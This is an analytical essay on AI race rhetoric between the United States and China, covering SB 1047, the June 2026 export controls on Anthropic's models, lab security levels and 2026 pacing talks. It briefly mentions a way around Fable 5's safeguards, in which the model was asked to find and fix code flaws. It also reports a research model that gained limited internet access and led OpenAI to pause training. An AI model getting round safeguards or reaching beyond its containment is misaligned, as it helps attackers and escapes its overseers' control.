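In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose it because it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly in his veto message that it covered models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The China argument was part of a successful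 campaign, but there is little sign that it decided the outcome.

The same argument failed more clearly in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. In July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote was a large exception to what Samm Sacks of New America, speaking to Transformer, called an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

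The administration then used its own powers against state AI laws. The AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race, sought to discourage them. In December, President Trump signed an order on overriding them, which the law firm Lathrop GPM describes as a forerunner of his June 2026 order on advanced AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so these measures were weaker than the ban the Senate had rejected. The Action Plan also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, so it was not purely deregulatory.

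Technology companies and investors have funded groups that keep making the argument. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements warning of the race and has argued that differing state laws would help China.

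Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should deregulate AI to win the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that a race exists, but argues that scrapping safety rules to win it would work only if a lead lasted, the rules slowed developers considerably, and the country ended up safer overall.

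Abiri finds that leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that abandoned its rules to gain a lead would lose the lead and still be without the rules. A short lead can still be valuable, because a company that finds software flaws a month before its rivals can help other people fix them.

The evidence on whether regulation slows developers down is weaker, because Abiri relies on companies' reports that good internal governance streamlines their work and on research about environmental rules. One review found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers plan new models years ahead, while AI labs release new models every few months, so a delay of several weeks is a relatively bigger setback for an AI lab.

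Abiri separates the safety dangers by when they might arrive. Weaker rules would soon make hacking and mass-produced disinformation easier, could later help small groups build biological weapons, and could eventually push companies to deploy AGI that nobody can control. Each country that deregulates to keep up adds to dangers that cross borders, which explains the title's play on mutually assured destruction.

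A similar dispute arises over military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies use the arms race to justify lower safety standards than the nuclear industry had to meet. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the formal study of technological risk. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks people already accept. He thought experts should estimate risks and elected governments should decide which to accept.

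Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers now do both, under the pretext of a race. Their history is a useful reply to anyone who thinks a Manhattan Project must sacrifice safety to speed, since a veteran of the original helped set the limits. But it makes the nuclear age look slightly better than it was, because the wartime managers didn't ask people living near Hanford how much risk they would accept from its reactors.

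### The June 2026 measures

The government's most forceful action on AI began after Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, turned out to be unusually good at hacking.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for testing the strongest models before release | New national security concerns, mainly about hacking |
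| June 12 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models | National security, with no details |
| June 26 | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners | A request from the government |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models | Officials had analyzed and approved Fable 5 |
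| Early August | The administration reportedly finished the voluntary system but did not publish it | None |

The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers models based on what they can do. Officials were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing such a model with other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with officials. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license. It mentions "global AI dominance" but does not name China.

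Not every clause of the executive order moved AI toward the security agencies. The Treasury Department leads a new center that coordinates the search for software flaws. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the agencies with most of the government's cybersecurity expertise only advise the center. CSIS saw the order as a victory for people who want AI to develop quickly.

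Ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much harsher step, directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a trade rule could apply within Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

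According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. A senior official told Lawrence (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

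The government still had not published the directive three days later, when Egan (2026) wrote *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Anthropic's account, which the company had good reason to make favorable, and an anonymous official's complaint.

The controls changed how other companies behaved. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but Sam Altman said the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The administration would screen the model's users (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on July 8.

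*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a licensing system in everything but name. *What Should Be Done*, a June 26, 2026 post from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reaches the same conclusion. The rules were still unpublished that October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so his two pieces are not independent sources.

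The 2024 Commission had imagined the government as a large customer whose orders the labs would fill first. In June 2026 the government left the labs in private hands but controlled who could use their best models, and when, without needing to buy anything.

### Hacking ability, race talk or a quarrel

Race language can't easily explain the timing of the June measures. American officials had talked about a race since 2017 and about a second Manhattan Project since early 2025, and through most of that time the Trump administration was removing rules. On his first day back in office, the president revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to the Center for American Progress, that order imposed few obligations, and they were small compared with the controls Trump's own officials later imposed. The race talk stayed much the same while the policy reversed, but in between, a company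 had built a model with a remarkable ability to break into computers.

The official explanations also support this. The June order bases its threshold on hacking ability, and the anonymous official complained about vulnerabilities. Officials talked about national leadership mainly when they loosened the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

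The form of the directive fits rivalry better. A model that can be tricked into helping hackers is also dangerous in the hands of an American criminal, yet the directive covered only foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Officials who thought mainly in terms of a contest between countries might well draw the line at citizenship. But they may have just used the law they had, since export controls were available at once and no statute let the government recall an AI model for being unsafe. Anthropic's statement called for such a statute, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

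A political quarrel is another possible explanation. Since February 2026 the Pentagon had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over its contract for classified work. That might help to explain why Anthropic got a directive and OpenAI got a request. It can't explain why OpenAI got a request, since OpenAI had signed its own classified contract with the Pentagon. The strength of the companies' models would explain both the directive and the request.

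The June measures fit securitization theory poorly, because the government took exceptional steps before it had persuaded any clear audience. Congress did not vote on the controls, and several senators wrote to ask what the new framework contained. The companies obeyed, but cutting a company off from its own customers on a Friday evening does not necessarily persuade it. Bigo's version of the theory fits better, because the government relied mostly on a classified test and a letter from the Commerce Department.

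### Scientists with ties to China

Rhetoric about a rival country can also affect people whose neighbors and colleagues associate them with it. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that talk of an AI arms race with China is racial as well as political. The rhetoric treats China and the United States as opposed civilizations, which makes cooperation look unnatural. It also revives older Western fears of Asia as a technologically gifted and inhuman enemy. McInerney's evidence is the rhetoric, so it can show what associations the language carries but not how many people act on them.

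The name of a government program has caused this kind of trouble before. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Its prosecutors also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, and several of those cases collapsed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, and the department ended the program a month later. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said that grouping cases under the China Initiative name had helped create a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

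Olsen said the department would keep pursuing Chinese espionage, and it later won a conviction against Linwei Ding. He was conceding that a label could do damage even where the cases were sound. His concession is some of the best evidence that a government's name for its work has effects of its own, although he was describing an impression he had not measured.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Most respondents also wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

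The survey can't show that talk about AI caused these fears. It covered every field, and its respondents had heard speeches about China but had also lived through prosecutions, a pandemic and a wave of anti-Asian violence. Frightened scientists may also have been more willing to reply. Still, an AI program that relies on such researchers is weaker if they stop applying for its grants.

By 2026, security rules put more pressure on AI workers than prosecutions did. The June directive didn't single out China, but it barred foreign employees from accessing the models their own company had built. Fortune (2026) reported that it applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the United States. Frontier labs employ many people born abroad, and the Chinese nationals among them could reasonably expect any narrower version of the rule to cover them.

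Race language can also be used to argue for openness, as Eric Schmidt did in 2017 when he called for easier immigration. Fear of a rival can lead a government to recruit foreign talent or to distrust it.

### Crash-program language without crash-program security

If using the label meant adopting the Manhattan Project's methods, AI labs would protect their work about as thoroughly as Los Alamos tried to. They have moved in that direction, mostly on their own initiative. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation of lab security. OpenAI has recruited CIA staff and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tent-like enclosures. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on its board.

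Anthropic has recruited staff from the American intelligence community to watch for risks inside the company, and its national security council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Meta's superintelligence lab has a building that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

The AI labs' locked doors and suspicion of insiders resemble General Groves's security measures on the Manhattan Project, but the labs had immediate reasons for these precautions that had nothing to do with the label. Someone had planted a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs. OpenAI describes its security as "a matter of national importance", so the national framing has influenced the company's public relations, though not necessarily its budget.

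The results fall well short of what a state program would need. A 2024 framework from the research organization RAND ranks the protection of model weights on five levels. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by the most capable spy agencies, and level 5 is meant to stop their highest-priority operations.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts them "at or just below" that level, so the companies may be close to it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who studied their security, said neither was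 fully at level 3 and that stopping China would take much more. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced government hackers.

Rosen explained that the gap persists because better protection would slow research. It would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive work. Groves accepted a similar slowdown when he compartmentalized his scientists' work. A company that believes it is in a race will be less willing to accept one, since its nearest competitor may not. Race language can therefore weaken security, even though the people who use it often mention Chinese theft.

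The labs' business makes wartime secrecy impossible. The Manhattan Project had one customer, while Anthropic said it had deployed the model it withdrew in June to hundreds of millions of people. A lab can guard its weights while selling access to the model, but it must constantly defend a system that strangers use all day. Anne Neuberger, formerly a deputy national security adviser, said the labs should "be required to do a lot more", and Rosen wanted the government to share classified warnings and expertise with them. Two years after the Commission's proposal, former officials were still asking for the kind of protection that most people would expect from a "Manhattan Project".

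### The same process in China

Chinese leaders also present AI as a security matter, in their own terms. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he told it to prepare for "unprecedented" risks. In People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a commanding height in the competition among major powers.

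In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government uses this language to mobilize local officials, companies, academics and the public. Zeng traced it to China's historical anxiety about falling behind in technology and the party's concern for its hold on power, with great-power rivalry adding to both. Zeng also thought the language could backfire, because a government that treats AI as a security matter tends to turn inward, which would hurt an industry that depends on foreign ideas and markets.

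In China's one-party state, Xi doesn't need to win a vote, but he does need mayors and company founders to act on his priorities. When he calls something a matter of security, they know it will affect their careers. Outsiders can't watch the internal discussions that follow, so *Mutually Assured Deregulation* infers their effect from public speeches and rule changes. Its main example is China's 2023 regulation of generative AI. An early draft would have required licenses for all such services, but officials dropped that requirement from the final version while keeping security assessments and strict control of political content. Rivalry may have helped persuade them to relax the rules for business, but it did not weaken the party's control over what chatbots can say.

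China has also restricted travel by its AI experts. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The officials worried that travelers might reveal China's progress, or that American authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations, much as Canada had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at Washington's request in 2018.

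These limits resemble the Manhattan Project more than most of what Washington has done, because they treat scientists themselves as carriers of secrets. The arrest and the American chip controls are an obvious motive for the limits. Beijing began describing AI as strategic high ground six years before an American commission proposed a Manhattan Project for it.

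## Whether softer wording changes a rival's behavior

In 2018 the Chinese government stopped talking about an industrial plan that had alarmed Washington, but continued to carry it out. This is the closest case to a test of whether milder language calms a rival, though the rival here was the United States.

### Made in China 2025

China launched Made in China 2025 in May 2015 to raise Chinese companies' share of high-technology markets such as robotics and electric vehicles. For a long time Americans hardly noticed. Chen's MacroPolo study, *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, counted articles that mentioned the plan. China's two main official outlets, Xinhua and People's Daily, published more than 1,400 from 2015 to 2017, while five leading American news outlets published 17 from 2014 to 2017. American coverage began to grow after MERICS, a Berlin think tank, published a 76-page analysis in December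 2016. China had promoted the slogan heavily for a year and a half without alarming many people in Washington, until specialists explained the policy behind it.

The plan then became a central target of the U.S. case for tariffs. The U.S. Trade Representative (USTR), the office that runs trade policy, mentioned it 116 times in its March 2018 report on unfair Chinese practices. In April the Trump administration announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and trade talks in early May ended without a deal. On May 17, by Chen's count, the plan all but vanished from Chinese official media. A leaked directive later confirmed that the Communist Party's propaganda department had ordered the media to stop mentioning it.

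American negotiators wanted China to stop subsidizing the industries in its Made in China 2025 plan and to accept restrictions on those industries' exports. They do not seem to have made silence about the plan a major demand. Chen calls China's silence a "concession in perception", and Chinese budgets support that description. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang left the plan out of his annual report for the first time in three years, while the science and technology budget rose 13.4% to about $53 billion (Meng, 2019, *Beijing vows to upgrade country’s manufacturing in ‘two sessions’ conference*). When the State Council also dropped the plan from its list of priorities for local governments, Orange Wang of the South China Morning Post concluded that Beijing had abandoned it in name only.

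President Trump presented China's silence about the plan as proof that he had made China give it up, according to PBS's *Made in China 2025*. The tariffs stayed, and in September 2024 the Biden administration finished a four-year review by strengthening them, with higher rates on electric vehicles, batteries and semiconductors (USTR, 2024). In December 2025 USTR ruled that China's policies for dominating the chip industry were unfair, according to *Section 301 tariffs*, a page on the law firm site International Trade Insights. In May 2026 Supply Chain Dive reported that a second review of the tariffs had started, and quoted a KPMG trade specialist who said they were no longer a "temporary trade measure". Seven years of quieter language had not stopped American officials from acting against the same kind of industrial planning.

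One American measure did ease in the week the coverage stopped, when Trump announced relief for ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that Washington had cut off from American components. Chen thinks this leniency may have encouraged Beijing to drop the slogan. By the spring of 2019, after three quarters in which Chinese official media had barely mentioned the plan, American newspapers were writing much less about it. Softer wording may have reduced the publicity, but nobody can say whether the tariffs would have gone higher otherwise.

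Chinese planners seem to have concluded that the fame of Made in China 2025 was a mistake. Jiao Xinwang, who heads a manufacturing think tank in China, said in MNI's *China To Stabilise Manufacturing's Share Of GDP* that the plan had made Chinese industry more technology-intensive but had caused disquiet in the West. He expected its successor to have less fanfare. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Mulls New Made-in-China Plan Despite US Call to Rebalance* (2025) reported that officials were drafting that successor and might prioritize chipmaking equipment. Macau Daily Times' *China weighs new industrial push despite US pressure to rebalance* quoted a person familiar with the discussions: "The name may change, but the intention to lead in advanced manufacturing is unchanged."

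The case is an imperfect test because Americans had already read the plan when Beijing stopped mentioning it. The silence could not hide anything and looked like evasion. Modest wording from the start might have worked better.

### A Manhattan Project that nobody announced

China has avoided grand language about its chipmaking machines from the start. In December 2025 Reuters reported a secret Chinese effort to build the machines that make the most advanced chips, which until then only a Dutch company could produce. Beijing had not announced a crash program, but people familiar with the work described it to Reuters as China's Manhattan Project. Four months later Kyle Chan used a similar phrase to a House committee.

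The label stuck because the effort, like the original Manhattan Project, had one hard technical goal, state direction and secrecy. A rival that discovers such a program can apply the label itself, even if the government running it uses softer wording.

A company can alarm a rival country without announcing a national project. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released a language model. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that within days Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". American politicians were reacting to what the model could do much more than to DeepSeek's wording.

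### Four ways to describe one program

Suppose the American government spent a fixed sum on a large AI program and only had to choose how to describe it. It could call the program a Manhattan Project, describe it in commercial or scientific terms, open it to other countries as a "CERN for AI", or say nothing. Nobody has run this comparison, so the entries in the table are judgments drawn from earlier programs.

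| Description | Funding | Guarding against spies | A rival's fear | Trust if spending contradicts the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-program language | Wins attention, though not always money | Justifies strict rules, but hurried managers resist the delay | Higher, mainly because losing sounds catastrophic | A small budget makes the next announcement easier to ignore |
| Commercial or scientific | Suits investors and research agencies better than defense committees | Harder, because customers and foreign colleagues need access | Lower while the civilian uses are visible | Large military contracts make the description look like a cover story |
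| International project | Partners share the cost but can withhold their share | Members have less reason to steal shared results | Low for members, possibly high for countries left out | One member's private program could end the arrangement |
| Silence | Needs private money or legislators who do not ask questions | Best on paper, though missing publications can be a clue | None until discovery, then probably severe | No broken promise, but secrecy suggests a hostile purpose |

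The Manhattan Project label has a weaker record of winning funding than its users might expect. Congress rejected the White House's request for the Energy Department office behind the Genesis Mission, while Ursula von der Leyen used the far gentler image of CERN for a €20 billion fund. China's science budget grew in the year its most famous industrial slogan disappeared. But Chinese leaders don't need votes from a legislature that can refuse them, so they lose less by dropping a slogan than an American president might.

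Commercial language reassures a rival only if the rival believes the program is commercial. China's AI+ plan describes AI as a tool for industry and sets no target for superintelligence, yet many Americans still see a race. A government using such language would be more convincing if it kept its military AI contracts separate and published them. A government that funded weapons and called it productivity research would damage trust more than one that had promised nothing.

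An international project does more than the other options to change what a rival can see and use, but it is the hardest to set up. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports a 2025 study in which Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet rejection to a suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance. They also argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. A CERN for AI that ran on American chips, on American soil and under American export rules would invite the same suspicion from Beijing, even if its name suggested cooperation.

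As a smaller step, Werner suggests giving countries supervised access to frontier models on secure hardware and helping them train their own specialists. This would address their fear of being left behind without handing over model weights. A rival could test the offer by trying to use the model, but it couldn't test softer wording this way.

Silence worked better for General Groves against Germany than against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside his laboratory. It also has drawbacks at home. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts to control nuclear weapons and argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation within organizations and the trust that cooperation needs. American AI companies can hardly stay silent anyway, because they raise money from investors, and a company that says nothing about its ambitions will have trouble financing a data center.

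### The case for strong language

Defenders of crash-program language make three claims for it: that it mobilizes people, shows resolve, and tells the truth about the stakes.

The argument that crash-program language helps a country mobilize rests on the size of the task. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the idea as uniting public and private talent around AI infrastructure, as the original project did for atomic work. A country may need new power plants, faster permits and more engineers at the same time, and citing a famous precedent signals to every agency that the work has priority. Even Werner, who opposes the race framing, calls competition with China essentially the only effective way to win support from both American parties for government spending on AI. She adds that the same argument made climate investments possible.

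Her concession is about fear of China, however, and a politician can invoke China without comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. The 2022 chip controls did not depend on that comparison. The label can also mislead the people it is supposed to mobilize. CSIS, for example, presents the U.S.-China Commission's proposal as a centralized, state-led effort, although the commission's members had contracts in mind.

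Some admirers of the Manhattan Project think people who invoke it remember the wrong part. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were talent and steady research money, and that China is applying them while America risks forgetting them. On this account, a president who invoked the Manhattan Project while cutting research budgets would be doing the opposite of what won the war. This is a good argument for copying the program, but it gives little support for using its name as a slogan.

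If softer wording tempts an ambitious rival, a government needs to show resolve. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that Beijing favors arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. The institute compares this expected cheating to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. If the institute is right, an American government that talks about cooperation instead of winning gets nothing in return.

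But the institute's reasoning applies to strong wording as well. The institute tells Americans to ignore what Beijing says and watch what it does, and Chinese analysts who followed the same advice would ignore a Manhattan Project label. Li Yan did much the same when he compared the Genesis order with budgets and power supplies. A government that has already taken expensive steps does not need a slogan to seem determined.

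The honesty argument is the strongest of the three. A government that expects AI to decide wars should arguably tell its citizens, and a soothing description of a dangerous technology would be a kind of deception. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, supports the premise. Späth writes that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, even though other countries can get by without frontier models of their own. He also gives real military examples. American planners used an AI system built partly on Anthropic's Claude to help choose over 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours. In an earlier test, a cell of 20 people with that system matched one of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

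Späth also describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which openly available models catch up with the best ones within months. This fits poorly with the idea of a race that one country wins permanently. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that AI products have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep a market. The essay argues that American superiority is worth having at the margin, but not worth abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

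It is honest to say that AI already matters in war, that companies are spending heavily on it and that a lead might be temporary, but misleading to use the name of a secret state project that had one customer and one goal. Honest wording would be harder to quote and might frighten a rival just as much, though the rival's fear would then have a real basis.

### What is wrong with the nuclear comparison

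Gibbons objects to the comparison on three points that she thinks earlier critics neglected: who gives the orders, how nuclear safety differs from AI safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She gives the most evidence for her argument about command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of a frontier lab is also one person making enormous decisions, but those decisions are about releasing products, and any harm comes later, when strangers use a released model for hacking or to help make biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that the nuclear world has no equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

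The Manhattan Project comparison directs attention to the wrong moment. Groves had to get one device built before the enemy did, and could then hand it to the Army. With AI, much of the danger begins when a company releases the product to millions of people, who may improve or misuse it. Gibbons concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of a deadline.

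Supporters of the comparison can reply that Gibbons's example helps their case. If a few chief executives hold too much power, a state project would give the decision to someone voters can remove, and the government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a release. Gibbons accepts that the comparison is useful for exposing the danger of leaving huge responsibilities to one person, but she also notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. Moving AI from a chief executive to a president would transfer the power without spreading it, unless Congress or the courts had a share.

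The historian Adam Tooze criticizes the comparison by looking at how AI is funded. In an October 2026 Financial Times column, he calls the Manhattan Project a model of state industrial policy run by experts, the kind that the Trump administration and Elon Musk oppose. AI, by contrast, came from private companies that had built search engines and advertising systems. They first funded it with their own cash and now depend on Wall Street. The people warning of catastrophe are therefore businessmen with large conflicts of interest, and when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slower pace, listeners immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own position.

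*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that the Manhattan Project comparison is too comforting. People who invoke it think of brilliant scientists and a won war and say less about Hiroshima. They also imply that they already know how the story ends. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that stopping AI work in 2026 might crash the stock market, which winding down the bomb project would not have done.

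Roosevelt could have canceled the bomb, at least in principle, at little cost to the wider economy, but an American president who wanted to halt AI would face investors, pension funds and builders with a stake in going on. Chinese analysts can see that stake and infer more from it about American persistence than from any official label. Reassuring words from Washington would not remove that stake.

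Tooze anticipates the reply that there is nothing wrong with a consoling story if it rallies allies for a fight they might win. He grants this but thinks the story leads people to underestimate how new the situation is. Supporters of the label could argue that it is a proposal as well as a description, and that a public Manhattan Project would solve the problem Tooze describes, which is AI in the hands of indebted companies. His best answer is that neither the Commission nor the Genesis order proposed a public project, since both relied on the same companies.

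His column also appeared in Chinese on October 8 in Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, so Chinese readers could see a Western historian dispute the label within a week of its publication in English.

### Guardrails and pacing in 2026

In 2026 some of the most prominent speakers switched from talking about a race to talking about restraint. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the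 Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The labs' conduct changed less than their language. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its own account, attributes this to a specific incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Training then resumed under tighter containment. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the research group Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks and beat the earlier trend. Anthropic also gave six people from the evaluation group METR access similar to its employees'. This matches Amodei's call for evaluators inside labs and lets outsiders see more without slowing the work.

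Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the usual objection to pacing, that China would win, misreads Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet missile lead. The room for a delay depends on the size of the American lead. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models in early December. A 90-day wait would use up a lead of that size if Chinese developers kept their pace. But American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer, and the delay would apply only to certain uses of those models.

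Governments changed their language too. In September Washington and Beijing agreed on a formal AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and in November Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

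Neither side visibly gave anything up. American agencies made their distillation accusations in the same month as the dialogue agreement, and the sanctions over Linwei Ding's thefts followed in October. China's state planning agency promised in early November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life, but the Five-Year Plan had already promised lifelong monitoring of AI systems in March, six months before the dialogue began.

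The talks may still matter, since two months is a short time to change a national program and the classified parts of both programs can't be observed. For now, the timing suggests that the softer language accompanied policies each side already had. The National Institute for Public Policy would say that Beijing never meant the softer language, but under its view of Chinese motives, no statement could count as evidence of good faith. Inspections could count as evidence, and so could use of the incident channel, because a government that reported an accident in one of its own laboratories would be giving its rival information that the rival wants.
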